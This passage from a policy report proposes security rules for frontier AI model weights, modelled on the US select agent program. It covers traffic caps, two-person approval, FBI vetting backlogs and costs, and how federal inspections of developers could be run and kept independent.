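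A rule for weights could require at least three controls, set up so that no single person, login or software flaw could defeat two of them. At least one should be in hardware that nobody can reconfigure over the network. If that control were the traffic cap, a thief would have to get past the data centre's physical barriers to change it.

Two-person approval also needs technical enforcement. If the second person approves only by clicking a button, someone who controls the software can bypass that step. The SL5 draft suggests splitting cryptographic secrets so that neither person can complete the operation alone. At least one of the two must hold the draft's highest level of private clearance.

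The automatic cut-off replaces the responders, so it has to work without waiting for a person. It should be easy to trigger and hard to reverse, so software or any security officer could close the connection, but reopening it would take two people. An attacker might deliberately cause false alarms until staff raised the threshold, so the company should investigate each cut-off before changing the settings.

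The developer needs both a fast cut-off and a cap on outgoing bandwidth. At 100 gigabits a second, a cut-off that takes ten seconds would let out 125 gigabytes, or an eighth of the one-terabyte model. With a cap of 3.1 megabits a second, it would let out about 4 megabytes. The cap also gives the developer days to correct a mistake in its detection system, so having both is worth some inconvenience.

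### How this compares with RAND and the SL5 draft

RAND recommends most of these controls but introduces them at different security levels. Each level in the table also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Subject | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | SL5 Task Force draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Dedicated devices for weights | Isolated weight storage | Completely isolated network, except for production use | No external connections; weight enclaves inside the isolated network |
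| Outbound traffic | Interfaces that make copying harder | Hardware limits on output rate | Strict limits on what may leave the isolated network | Hardware cap on each enclave |
| Encryption | Encrypted storage with managed keys | Confidential computing, when available | No alternative way to recover a key | Keys inside the AI chip, out of reach of the host computer |
| Approval | Multiparty authorisation for sensitive actions | Same | Supervised physical access for everyone | Two-person approval, including a top-level custodian |
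| Premises | Guarded or locked data centres; regular sweeps | More guards; no personal devices near the weights | Still more guards; rigorous device inspections | Shielded rooms, interlocking entrance doors and timed alarm response |
| Independent layers | Two | Four | Eight | Layered zones around the secure room |

Confidential computing uses hardware to hide data from the rest of the machine while a chip works on it. RAND introduces this and the output limit at SL4, so the five digital controls come closest to that level. They wouldn't reach it on their own, because RAND also expects audited hardware, repeated test attempts to steal the weights, and a security team with experience of intelligence agencies.

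The evidence for the higher levels is weaker. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed sharply over SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

The SL5 draft bases its facility requirements on the standards for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous enclosure with radio shielding, normally without windows. Nobody may bring in a wireless device. Traffic from a weight enclave must run through physically protected cables between buildings, even if it is encrypted.

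The draft's alarm times resemble those for pathogens. Responders have 15 minutes if the sensitive material is locked in approved containers and five if it's accessible outside them. A server with the weights loaded seems closer to the second case. Five minutes could be fast enough to stop someone unscrewing a server but is far too slow to stop an 80-second transfer, so the developer needs the traffic cap as well as the guards.

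The draft allows only tested and digitally signed code to run inside an enclave, and staff may not write and run programs there interactively. These rules would make it harder for a thief to compress the weights before sending them. They would also slow ordinary research, so the draft lets AI models run less restricted experiments elsewhere on the isolated network.

The SL5 draft covers training and internal use, so it doesn't explain how a company could sell access to the model over the internet. RAND also exempts production use from isolated storage and calls for more research on serving customers securely. If Congress required SL5 today, a developer might have to stop selling access to its best model, though it might be able to continue under a rule based on SL4 controls.

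### What developers have in place

Developers publish few figures about how they protect weights. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description would help an attacker. Anthropic gave one of the fuller public accounts in May 2025, when it said it was limiting outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights and requiring two people to authorise access to them. It aimed these measures mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not publish the bandwidth limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

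SL5 remains a goal for the industry. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. In its March 2026 draft, the Task Force thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions, though this doesn't mean that either endorses every requirement or that their companies meet them all.

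Developers can't yet buy some of the equipment they would need to close the gap. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, whereas the draft calls for an AI chip that protects itself even if an attacker controls the server. New hardware features take years to develop, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to press its suppliers now.

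The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that data centres for frontier training are a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. It predicts that capable states and sophisticated insiders will target them. A certificate for ordinary commercial hosting is therefore weak evidence that a site can protect frontier weights.

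A government agency could learn more by asking each developer, in confidence, for the size of the smallest usable copy of its model, the combined speed of its outbound connections, and the time its staff took to detect and stop a transfer in the last unannounced drill. If the copy could leave in six hours and staff took nine to stop the transfer, the developer would have to lower the cap on outbound speed or respond faster before it could keep designated weights at that site.

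## Estimating the volume, delay and cost of vetting

A developer can decide when to install a traffic cap, but it has to wait for the government to vet its engineers. When the FBI began checking laboratory staff in 2003, it missed the legal deadline, and officials had to let nearly 3,000 people work with select agents before their checks were finished.

### The missed deadline of 2003

The FBI started its checks on 14 April 2003, and everyone with access needed a completed check by 12 November. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005), applications were due before the checks began, but only 1,108 of the eventual 9,720 arrived on time. By August, 5,809 people were waiting.

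About 41 percent of the applications lacked something the FBI needed, such as a form or legible fingerprints. Analysts sent thousands of letters asking for the missing items and sometimes waited months for an answer. Vetting complete applications could also be slow, because some courts kept only paper records and some hospitals were reluctant to share mental health histories. The FBI said gathering everything for one application could take from two weeks to six months.

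The FBI had borrowed 18 specialists from the system that checks gun buyers. On 31 October, less than two weeks before the deadline, it replaced them with nine permanent employees who needed training, and its capacity fell from about 1,200 checks a month to 500. Three days later, the Select Agent Program's *Additional Information on the Interim Final Rule* (2003) still put the capacity at about 1,200.

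Under that notice, people whose complete applications reached the FBI by the deadline could provisionally keep their existing access until the government approved or refused them. As of 12 November, the FBI had complete applications pending from 2,947 people. Another 908 people had incomplete applications and could no longer work with select agents. The FBI cleared the backlog on 31 May 2004, according to its *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group* (2009), so some people may have had provisional access for more than six months.

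A law on weights could cause a similar rush. If five developers each submitted 200 people, the FBI could check all 1,000 in two months even at its reduced 2003 capacity. If each submitted 5,000, the same staff would need more than four years to check all 25,000. Congress should therefore start with the people who can copy raw weights and add other roles later. The FBI should also test the form on a few hundred applicants first, so it can fix confusing questions before the rest apply.

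### How long a records check takes

The FBI aims to finish each check within 45 days. In 2009 it reported that it had met this goal for more than 95 percent of applications since clearing a backlog. That figure is 17 years old, so anyone planning a new system should ask for a current one.

The number of pending applications allows a rough test of the FBI's claim. From 19 September to 31 December 2004, the FBI completed 937 checks, or about nine a day, while roughly 330 applications were pending. Dividing 330 by nine gives an average wait of about 36 days, which is consistent with the 45-day goal.

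An applicant can wait longer than the official figure. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General noted that the FBI had stopped counting incomplete applications in its backlog, so a scientist who forgets a signature might wait two months without being counted as late.

Incomplete forms are still common. In 2024 the FBI listed frequent mistakes, including missing signatures, unanswered questions and nicknames that aren't versions of a real name. It also didn't accept electronic fingerprints, so new applicants had to submit them on cards.

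Registering a new laboratory can take far longer than checking a person. Of the seven new laboratories that the Federal Select Agent Program approved in 2024, only one had applied that year, and one had applied in 2019. That laboratory may have spent some of the time on construction or repairs, but a developer could not wait five years for permission to hold its own model. A law on model weights should give existing developers provisional registration while inspectors review their applications.

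### Who pays for the check

The FBI's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission* (2024) puts the bureau's average cost at $266 per check, or about $800,000 for the 3,007 applications it received in fiscal year 2023. An applicant spends about $22 on a photograph, postage and travel, not counting the fee that many police departments charge for taking fingerprints. The laboratory pays for the time its staff spend on the paperwork and for its own suitability assessment.

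AI developers can easily afford $266 per person, so Congress should charge them for the checks. A fee would also let the FBI hire more analysts as applications increased, without waiting for Congress to raise its budget. Developers should pay the same amount whether the applicant passes or fails, so the FBI has no financial reason to approve people.

### A formula for yearly checks

The number of checks needed each year depends on how many people have access, how long an approval lasts and how often people leave:

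**Yearly checks = people with access × (1 ÷ years of validity + yearly turnover)**

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with select agents. Approvals last three years, so if everyone stayed, about 2,970 people would renew each year. The program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, which leaves about 1,240, or 14 percent of the approved population, for newcomers and people approved at more than one site.

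The formula somewhat overestimates renewals, because people who leave within three years never renew. It implies that 2,970 of the 3,007 applications in fiscal 2023 were renewals, leaving only 37 from new applicants. The FBI says that only about 65 percent of applicants in fiscal 2020 were renewing.

A more accurate formula allows for early departures:

**Yearly checks = people with access × yearly turnover ÷ (1 − share who stay until renewal)**

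In a program of constant size, the share of applications that are renewals equals the share of people who stay long enough to renew. If that share is 65 percent after three years, and people leave at a steady rate, turnover is about 14 percent a year. The formula then gives about 3,650 checks a year, which is between the 3,007 applications in fiscal 2023 and the 4,210 approvals in 2024. It is also close to the average of about 3,800 checks a year implied by the FBI's totals for April 2009 and July 2024, although approvals lasted five years until 2011.

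Turnover could be much higher at an AI company. At 30 percent a year, about 41 percent of people would still be there after three years (e^(−0.3 × 3)). The table applies both formulas to companies of different sizes and calculates the cost from the first, higher estimate.

| People with access | Yearly checks, simple formula | Yearly checks, allowing for early departures | FBI cost at $266 per check |
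|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 127 | 101 | $34,000 |
| 1,000 | 633 | 506 | $168,000 |
| 5,000 | 3,170 | 2,530 | $842,000 |

A single developer with 5,000 vetted people could therefore need about as many checks as the whole select agent program. Five such developers would need roughly 1,300 checks a month, more than the FBI could handle at its 2003 peak. If each had only 200 vetted people, the five would need about 53 a month. The workload depends far more on how access is defined, which determines how many people need vetting, than on which formula is used. The simple formula is good enough for deciding how many analysts to hire, since a little spare capacity is useful.

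For either formula, the agency should ask each developer how many people the rule covers and how many of those jobs were filled by a new person in the past year. Total headcount is a poor substitute because the largest developers have thousands of employees, many of whom work in sales, law or customer support and never have access to the weights.

Both formulas also assume that the company stays the same size. If a 200-person group grows to 300 in a year, the company has to vet 100 additional people as well as the replacements for those who leave. A company that vets everyone at once will have many renewals due at the same time three years later. To spread the work out, the agency could give the first approvals different lengths, from two to four years.

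### How many people would be waiting

The number of new employees waiting at any time is roughly the number hired each month multiplied by the delay in months. A group of 200 with 30 percent annual turnover hires five people a month, so a six-month delay leaves 30 people waiting. The table shows the results for other delays. The first row uses the FBI's 45-day goal, and the other rows use assumed delays for a clearance-style investigation.

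| Time to approve a new employee | Waiting in a group of 200 | Waiting in a group of 5,000 | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 8 | 188 | 4 percent |
| 3 months | 15 | 375 | 8 percent |
| 6 months | 30 | 750 | 15 percent |
| 9 months | 45 | 1,125 | 23 percent |

The share doesn't depend on the company's size, but it rises quickly if the company is growing. If the group grew from 200 to 300 people in a year, it would need about 175 new people, including replacements. With a six-month delay, almost 90 would be waiting for vetting at once.

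These delays could cost far more than the checks. Suppose an engineer costs a developer $500,000 a year and does half as much useful work while waiting. With 30 people waiting, the developer loses $7.5 million a year. Even at $10,000 each, the 127 checks for that group would cost only about $1.3 million. The developer should therefore be willing to pay a much higher fee if the money goes to hiring investigators who shorten the wait.

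People who apply early enough to renew an approval shouldn't have to wait. The Federal Select Agent Program starts reminding laboratories 180 days before an approval expires and accepts renewal forms in the last 90 days. That leaves enough time for a 45-day check but not for a nine-month investigation. A law on model weights should keep an approval valid until officials decide on the renewal, as long as the employee applied on time and no new concern has come up.

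### Whether AI can speed up clearances

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, claims that AI is making checks much faster. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official describes trying to use AI for "little tiny decisions" that it then passes to a human.

The quotation seems to describe AI speeding up individual steps, not completing a whole investigation in hours. Software can check a form for gaps or compare an address with public records almost instantly. Such checks could have saved the FBI a lot of time in 2003, when thousands of applications arrived incomplete. But software can't make a former colleague available for an interview or find a paper file in a county courthouse.

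If an investigation takes 180 days, 60 of them for records work, cutting the records work to one day would be a big improvement, but a new engineer would still wait 121 days, or about four months. The time saved could also vary between applicants. The software would have many records to compare for an American with a long credit history, but a researcher who recently arrived from India may have few records it can search, so a person might have to do most of the work by hand.

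Developers shouldn't plan on getting clearances in hours until the agency publishes the total time from application to decision. The agency should report the median and the slowest tenth of cases separately, because an average can hide the few people who wait a year. It should also have human investigators recheck a random sample of the cases in which AI found no problems, since a slow check would be better than a fast one that misses hidden foreign payments.

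### What the rules cost pathogen research

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) made the best-known attempt to measure how the select agent rules affected research. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, they counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws and examined who wrote them.

After 2002, more scientists entered the field, they published more papers, and more organisations worked together. But the number of papers per dollar fell sharply. *Pathogen Security*, a review of these regulations, gives the study's figures for the two pathogens and for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium used as a comparison. The last column shows the change in cost per paper, calculated from those figures.

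| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* reports that select agent research became roughly two to five times as expensive and that the laws restricted international collaboration. Some of the increase had causes other than the laws, because the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive to study. Dividing by that bacterium's increase leaves anthrax research about 3.7 times as expensive as before and Ebola research about 1.5 times.

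Even those adjusted figures probably overstate how much the rules reduced research output per dollar. Research funding rose after the 2001 attacks, just as the rules took effect. Funding can rise within a year, but a new laboratory may take several years to publish its first results, so papers per dollar would have fallen for a while even without the rules. The comparison with *Klebsiella* corrects for this only if that field received a similar increase in funding, which seems unlikely.

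The kind of research may also have changed, and *Pathogen Security* points out that the study didn't account for this. For example, testing an anthrax vaccine in animals costs much more than sequencing a gene and may produce no more papers.

The gap between anthrax and Ebola is another reason for caution, since the same laws covered both. Ebola laboratories already had very strict containment, so the rules may have added less to their costs. Anthrax may also have received more of the new money because the 2001 letters contained it. The study can't separate these explanations.

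The study also can't separate the cost of vetting from the cost of the locks, inventories, training and inspections that the rules required. A $266 check that usually takes about six weeks is unlikely to account for much of a fivefold increase. The study is decent evidence that the rules as a whole made research less efficient, but a poor guide to what vetting alone would cost an AI company.

Congress could phase in the checks at random to get better evidence on how vetting for access to model weights affects hiring and projects. At each developer, a randomly chosen half of the teams might start in January and the rest in July. If the vetted teams took longer to fill jobs or finish projects during those six months, vetting would be the most likely reason. Teams with access to the most dangerous weights should all start in January, because leaving them unvetted for an experiment would be too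 risky.

### Ways to shorten the wait

#### Provisional access

Provisional access would prevent a shutdown when the law takes effect, as it did for pathogens in 2003. But provisional access in 2003 had no fixed end date, and people could keep all the access they already had. The same terms would be riskier for weights, because an engineer could copy a whole model in minutes, before the FBI finished the check.

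While the FBI vets existing employees, they should keep only the permissions they need for their current work and gain no new ones. The FBI could run the fastest searches first, such as terrorist watchlists and arrest warrants, and stop this provisional access immediately if it found a serious problem. Provisional access should expire after 90 days unless the FBI explains what it's still waiting for. New employees don't need provisional access, because they can start on an interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

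#### Approvals that move with the person

Few scientists seem to use an existing approval at a second laboratory, although the pathogen rules allow it without a new check. At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 9,225 access approvals for 8,902 people, so about 320 approvals were for additional sites.

The arrangement helps someone who works at two laboratories at once, but not necessarily someone who changes jobs. Once a laboratory ends a scientist's access, the next laboratory has to start again with a new form and fingerprints. AI engineers often move between developers, so a law on weights should keep the government's approval valid, and the FBI's alerts running, for perhaps six months after they leave. If 40 percent of a developer's new hires already had approval, the number waiting in a group would fall from 30 to 18.

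The main danger of letting an approval carry over to a new employer is that one mistaken approval could give a spy access to several companies' weights. An engineer might also leave just before the first company finishes investigating a suspicious transfer. Before an approval carries over, the first company should have to tell the government about any open security case, and the government should put the approval on hold until it has looked into the case. The new employer would still do its own suitability assessment.

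#### Reusing security clearances

In October 2003, the Defense Department asked the FBI to exempt 400 of its employees because they already had security clearances. An interagency group refused because the 2002 Act didn't allow exemptions on that basis. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General also found that the FBI check covered some databases that clearance investigators didn't routinely search, including one on foreign terrorists.

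The refusal was reasonable under that law, but a new law could let officials avoid repeating work. For someone with a recent clearance, they could search only the databases that the earlier investigation didn't cover. They would need to confirm that the clearance was still active and that no agency had since raised a concern. Otherwise, they might wrongly trust someone whose finances or foreign ties had changed since the investigation.

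#### Priority for urgent jobs

The Federal Select Agent Program can speed up a person's vetting for good cause, such as a public health emergency, a national security need or a short visit by a prominent researcher. A developer might also need faster vetting if the only two administrators who could restore a damaged system resigned in the same week.

However, every developer will think its own hires are urgent, and moving one person up the queue makes someone else wait longer. The agency could let each developer mark up to 5 percent of its yearly applications as urgent, with extra places only for emergencies. An urgent application should get an analyst sooner but go through the same checks, because a foreign intelligence service would quickly learn to send applicants for any job with easier checks.

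#### Better forms

The cheapest improvement would be to take fingerprints electronically and use an online form that can't be submitted with missing answers. This would have caught many of the mistakes that delayed applications in 2003, without weakening the check. Companies could also ask people to apply as soon as they accept a job offer, so that the 45 days pass while they finish their notice period at their current job. Applying early wouldn't help a researcher moving from abroad if the FBI kept its rule that applicants must already be in the United States.

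However, an online system would hold the names of everyone who can access the most valuable weights, so the government would have to protect it as carefully as the developers protect the weights.

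## Inspecting the company and keeping the inspector independent

A developer could promise to vet its engineers and cap its outbound traffic, then quietly drop both measures if they delayed a product launch. The select agent program sends federal inspectors into laboratories to catch similar failures.

### What happens during an inspection

CDC or APHIS inspects a laboratory before registering it and again before each renewal, normally every three years. Between renewals, each laboratory gets at least one "verification" inspection, which concentrates on the areas where violations are most likely. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the program decided in February 2017 to make all verification inspections unannounced. The program aims to inspect maximum-containment laboratories,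 which handle viruses such as Ebola, every year.

A simple laboratory might get one or two inspectors for a day, while a large one might get ten for a couple of weeks. Inspectors work through checklists, read plans and records, interview staff, look at the rooms and barriers, and check the number of vials against the inventory. Some laboratories told GAO that inspectors spent too long on clerical details, such as matching "Rob" in one record to "Robert" in another.

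Inspectors grade each violation as low, moderate or serious. The laboratory examples in the table come from the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, and the last column lists suggested equivalents for model weights.

| Grade | Laboratory example | Possible equivalent for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The list of approved people is out of date | The list still names someone whose account the company has closed |
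| Moderate | A lead scientist left and nobody did a full inventory audit | A team leader left and nobody checked for copies of the weights |
| Serious | An unapproved person had access to an agent | An unvetted engineer could copy the weights |

A laboratory normally has 30 days to fix its violations. One with several serious violations or repeated ones can agree to a corrective action plan, which has a longer timetable and requires regular progress reports. When a danger is limited to one room or one scientist's work, the program can stop that work and let the rest continue. In the worst cases, it can suspend or revoke the laboratory's registration, or refer the case for a fine or to the FBI.

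### What the inspection figures show

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections, about 0.85 per registered laboratory. CDC did 119 alone, APHIS did 24 alone, and they did 53 together. The program did not suspend or revoke any registrations. One laboratory started a corrective action plan, and the program referred one laboratory to APHIS investigators for a possible fine over its inventory and records.

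The program also notified the FBI of 14 matters. Nine were the year's reported losses, and two involved agents that were found in the wrong place or not listed in the inventory. The other three involved a trespasser who never entered a registered space, a former employee associated with a loss, and a suspected phishing email.

In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 inspection reports and sent 88 percent of them within its target of 30 business days. The average was 19 days. A lapse in government funding, which limited operations for six weeks that autumn, delayed 19 of the 20 late reports. The program had met its target every time in the previous three years. In 2016, by contrast, 27 percent of CDC's reports were late and one took 224 business days. Only two inspection findings in 2025 were urgent enough for the program to demand immediate action.

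These figures show that inspectors visit often and usually report quickly, but not how many problems they miss. An inspector who missed every problem could still report on time, and a laboratory that had fooled its inspectors would look the same in the statistics as one with excellent security.

Passing an inspection also shows only that a laboratory meets the rules, and the rules may be too weak. In 2008 GAO compared security at five maximum-containment laboratories and found that CDC had approved two of them despite their weaknesses. The other three had nearly all the controls GAO looked for, but only because the agencies that owned or controlled them had imposed extra requirements. The stricter Tier 1 rules came later.

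The program could measure what its inspectors miss by planting harmless violations at cooperating laboratories. If officials planted 20 and inspectors found 12, that result would be a much better measure of the inspections than the number of suspensions is.

### How live anthrax left an inspected laboratory

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, irradiated anthrax spores to kill them and then sent them to other laboratories for research and for testing detection equipment. In May 2015 a company in Maryland found that a sample it had received could still grow. The Defense Department then discovered that Dugway had shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories around the world over 12 years. Nobody became infected, according to GAO.

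Dugway's staff thought the spores were dead, so they sent them out without the approval and precautions that live anthrax requires. An inspector could have found every barrier in place and every record in order without learning that some spores had survived the radiation. To find that out, the inspector would have had to test the treated material, or at least examine the evidence that the method killed every spore.

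Some experts told GAO that the program had put too little emphasis on verifying that laboratory procedures were safe and effective. The program replied that this was the laboratories' responsibility. In January 2017, however, it added requirements for laboratories to validate the methods they use to kill agents.

The program also had no reliable count of such failures. It knew of ten between 2003 and 2015, but GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) concluded that the true total was unknown, partly because the reporting forms had no field for identifying them. A private laboratory had also repeatedly sent the toxic form of ricin to a Homeland Security training centre since 2011, and the department discovered the mistake only in November 2016. In both cases the recipient found the error, not an inspector.

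A developer could make the same kind of mistake with storage drives. If its wiping software skips part of each drive, staff may certify hundreds of drives as clean and send them to a recycler with pieces of the weights still on them. An inspector should pick a few wiped drives at random and try to recover the data.

### When the regulator runs laboratories too

CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that the select agent program regulates. An inspector who finds a serious violation in one of these laboratories could embarrass the agency that pays the inspector's salary.

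The agencies have tried to separate running laboratories from inspecting them. In 2003 CDC moved its part of the program into an office with no registered laboratories. Since 2012, an agreement has required APHIS to lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and a 2015 amendment assigned CDC to lead inspections of the Agriculture Department's. But GAO found that after the amendment, APHIS still led at least three inspections of Agriculture Department laboratories in 2015, including one of its own. Officials said they had overlooked the amendment.

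The need for expertise made it harder to keep CDC from inspecting its own laboratories. CDC inspectors still took part in those inspections because they knew more about human diseases than APHIS inspectors, some of whom said they depended on CDC colleagues to fill gaps in their knowledge.

The program's sanctions record adds to the concern. It suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, and only one belonged to a federal laboratory. Neither department had ever fined a federal laboratory. The health department's inspector general considers such fines pointless because the money would only move within the government. That is a fair argument against fines, but it doesn't explain why the program didn't refer health department laboratories for investigation over two incidents in 2014 when it had referred other laboratories for similar ones.

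The arrangement has some benefits. Inspectors can ask agency scientists about unfamiliar equipment, and CDC officials said that being in an emergency response office helped them react quickly to the Dugway shipments. Great Britain puts more distance between the two sides, since its Health and Safety Executive owns none of the laboratories it inspects. Congress made a similar choice for nuclear power in 1974, when it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because critics said the old Atomic Energy Commission couldn't both promote and regulate the industry.

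### What GAO recommended

GAO judged the program against five requirements for good oversight: independence, the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, transparency and the power to enforce the rules. It found shortcomings in all five.

GAO concluded that the program had never formally assessed which laboratory activities were the most dangerous. Many experts thought inspectors spent too much time counting vials, which does little to prevent theft. British and Canadian inspectors don't count vials at every visit.

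The program was also short of skilled people. CDC had 7 vacancies among its 51 inspector positions, and APHIS had only 11 positions. Some APHIS inspectors spent up to three quarters of their time travelling. One security specialist also had to inspect ventilation systems, which were outside his field. Laboratories sometimes waited more than a year for approval of major changes, and one said it had lost a grant as a result.

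CDC and APHIS had no joint strategy either. CDC's inspectors described their mission as reducing thefts, losses and releases, while APHIS promised "superior customer service" in its mission statement. A regulator that sees laboratories as customers may find it harder to shut one down.

GAO made 11 recommendations on six subjects, five of which it raised with both agencies. GAO has since marked all 11 as implemented. The table shows what the program did and what could still go wrong.

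| Recommendation | What the program did | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Document whom the APHIS program director reports to | Set up monthly meetings with the APHIS administrator's office in 2018 | The director still works for an agency that owns laboratories |
| Follow the agreement on who inspects whom | Adopted a joint procedure in December 2017; the directors check assignments every two weeks | The lead agency may still need the other's experts |
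| Review conflicts of interest regularly | Commissioned an outside review, finished in March 2019, and began acting on its eight recommendations | The program hired the reviewer |
| Target the riskiest activities | Scored laboratories on size, agents and past violations | A laboratory with undiscovered problems can get a good score |
| Decide what to share with laboratories | Chose common violations, equipment failures and good practices | Laboratories may not learn the details of a particular failure |
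| Plan staffing and training together | Assessed both and created 18 courses for inspectors | Courses don't prove that inspectors find more problems |

The new scoring system only partly answers GAO's concern about targeting. GAO asked which activities were most dangerous, and the program responded by ranking whole laboratories. A faulty procedure like Dugway's wouldn't raise a laboratory's compliance score until someone discovered it.

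### Agents that nobody knew were there

Inspectors visit registered laboratories, so they are unlikely to find an agent kept at an unregistered site. In July 2014, staff at the National Institutes of Health found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room that another agency used on the NIH campus.

Officials have learned of at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered sites since 2003, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary of a federal notice by the training company Learn Laws. Some of the samples belonged to scientists who had left without handing them over. Others were labeled with outdated names or had sat unused since before the rules existed.

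In January 2024 the CDC proposed a duty to report discoveries, which it defined as finding an agent that the person or institution didn't know was there. A notice of 8 September 2026 continues that effort by proposing a dedicated form, because people currently report discoveries on a form for thefts, losses and releases. Comments are due by 9 November. The duty would apply as soon as the agent was found, whether or not the site was registered.

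Forgotten copies are probably even more likely with weights, because making one takes a single command. A researcher might save an early checkpoint under a project nickname and then leave the company. The developer can search its storage for files that exactly match known weights, but a compressed copy wouldn't match, so the developer should also look for very large files that nobody can explain, including in old cloud accounts and backups.

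The law should encourage people to report what they find. A company that reports a forgotten copy of the weights within a day and checks who opened it shouldn't face a penalty for the discovery itself. Inspectors should treat the copy as a serious violation if they find it first, or if the company knew about it and said nothing.

### What an inspector of weights should test

The inspector should try to make each important protection fail, because only reading the developer's security plan would repeat the mistake made at Dugway.

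| Question | Evidence on paper | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Can an unvetted employee copy the weights? | The access list | Give a tester that employee's permissions and ask for a copy |
| Would the company stop a theft? | The response plan | Start a transfer without warning the security team and time the response |
| Do people lose access when they leave? | Signed departure forms | Try the old logins and keys of ten people who left recently |
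| Does the company know where its copies are? | The list of approved systems | Search systems that supposedly hold no weights |
| Would staff report suspicious behaviour? | Training records | Have a volunteer make improper requests and count the reports |

The tests should use a dummy file, so that a mistake doesn't leak the real model. It would contain random numbers but have the same size and protections as the weights. The inspector would learn far more from such a test than from a written promise to respond promptly. For example, if a one-terabyte dummy leaves at 10 gigabits a second and the security team takes four minutes to cut the connection, 300 gigabytes, or 30 percent of the file, will have gone.

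A few failed attempts don't prove that a system is safe. If testers make 20 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The inspector should therefore vary the methods and spend more time on routes that nobody has tried.

The inspectors would become targets for foreign intelligence services because they would know each company's weaknesses. They need the same full vetting as engineers who can copy weights. They should work in pairs, leave with no copy of any model, and keep their findings on a system as well protected as the developer's own.

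### How often to inspect

An inspection every three years would be much too rare for a company that changes its software every day. Suppose an engineer accidentally opens a route to the weights and someone closes it 30 days later. One surprise inspection a year would have about an 8 percent chance of falling within those 30 days. Four a year at random times would raise the chance to about a third.

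The agency should do a full inspection every year, run surprise tests at least four times a year, and inspect again whenever a developer starts using a new data centre for designated weights. Between inspections, the company's systems could automatically send the agency a daily summary, including total outbound traffic, changes to the access list and any cut-offs. The summary shouldn't contain anything that would help a thief who intercepted it.

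Cloud providers with usable weights need the same inspections, and so do federal agencies that run frontier models on their own computers. If the inspector were more lenient with a Pentagon data centre than with a private one, a foreign intelligence service would have a good reason to attack the Pentagon's copy.

Inspecting AI developers wouldn't need a huge staff. Assigning ten inspectors to each of five developers would take 50 people, about as many as the inspector positions CDC had in 2017. Finding people with the right skills would be harder, because a developer can pay a good security engineer far more than the government usually does. Congress could charge developers for inspections and exempt the agency from normal federal pay limits. Congress should also make inspectors wait a year or two before taking a job at a company they inspected, so that they don't go easy on a future employer.

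### Sanctions the government would be willing to use

Officials are unlikely to shut down a developer whose models the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use every day, and the developer would know it. The select agent program's power to stop one activity at a time is a better starting point.

After a serious finding, the agency could first stop the company from giving more people access to the weights. If the company didn't fix the problem within 30 days, the agency could forbid it to start training a new designated model or to move weights to another site. The company could lose its lead over a competitor after a delay of even a month, but hospitals and government offices could keep using the existing model. Only an immediate danger, such as a theft in progress, would justify an order to disconnect the weights altogether.

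Officials might still hesitate to use these powers against an important supplier, so Congress could make the first two orders automatic after a serious finding unless the head of the agency signed a waiver and explained it to Congress. The agency head would then be responsible for any leniency. The company should be able to appeal quickly to someone outside the agency, because an inspector could make a mistake or be pressured to punish a company that had angered the White House.

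### Federal inspectors, private auditors and embedded evaluators

Inspectors could also come from outside the government. The White House accord of September 2026 and Illinois's SB 315, a measure on frontier AI, both provide for private auditors. Another option is embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company for long periods, as METR's staff are doing at Anthropic.

| | Federal inspector | Private auditor | Embedded evaluator |
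|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Good if the agency neither buys nor promotes AI, but open to political pressure | Poor if the company chooses and pays the auditor | Poor if the company can end the placement |
| Skill | Can use classified intelligence, but struggles to hire | Can pay market salaries and compare several companies | Knows the models well, but may know less about physical security or spies |
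| Access | Whatever the law allows, without notice | Whatever the contract allows | Daily, within limits the company sets |
| Power to order changes | Yes | No | No |

Private auditors could start soonest, because security firms already employ people who test computer systems. But an auditor who hopes a developer will hire them again has a reason to understate a serious problem. The agency could solve much of this problem by assigning auditors itself, changing them every two or three years and paying them from a fund that all developers support. It should also repeat a random sample of their tests. If an auditor reported finding no way to copy the weights and federal inspectors found one the next week, the agency could stop using that auditor.

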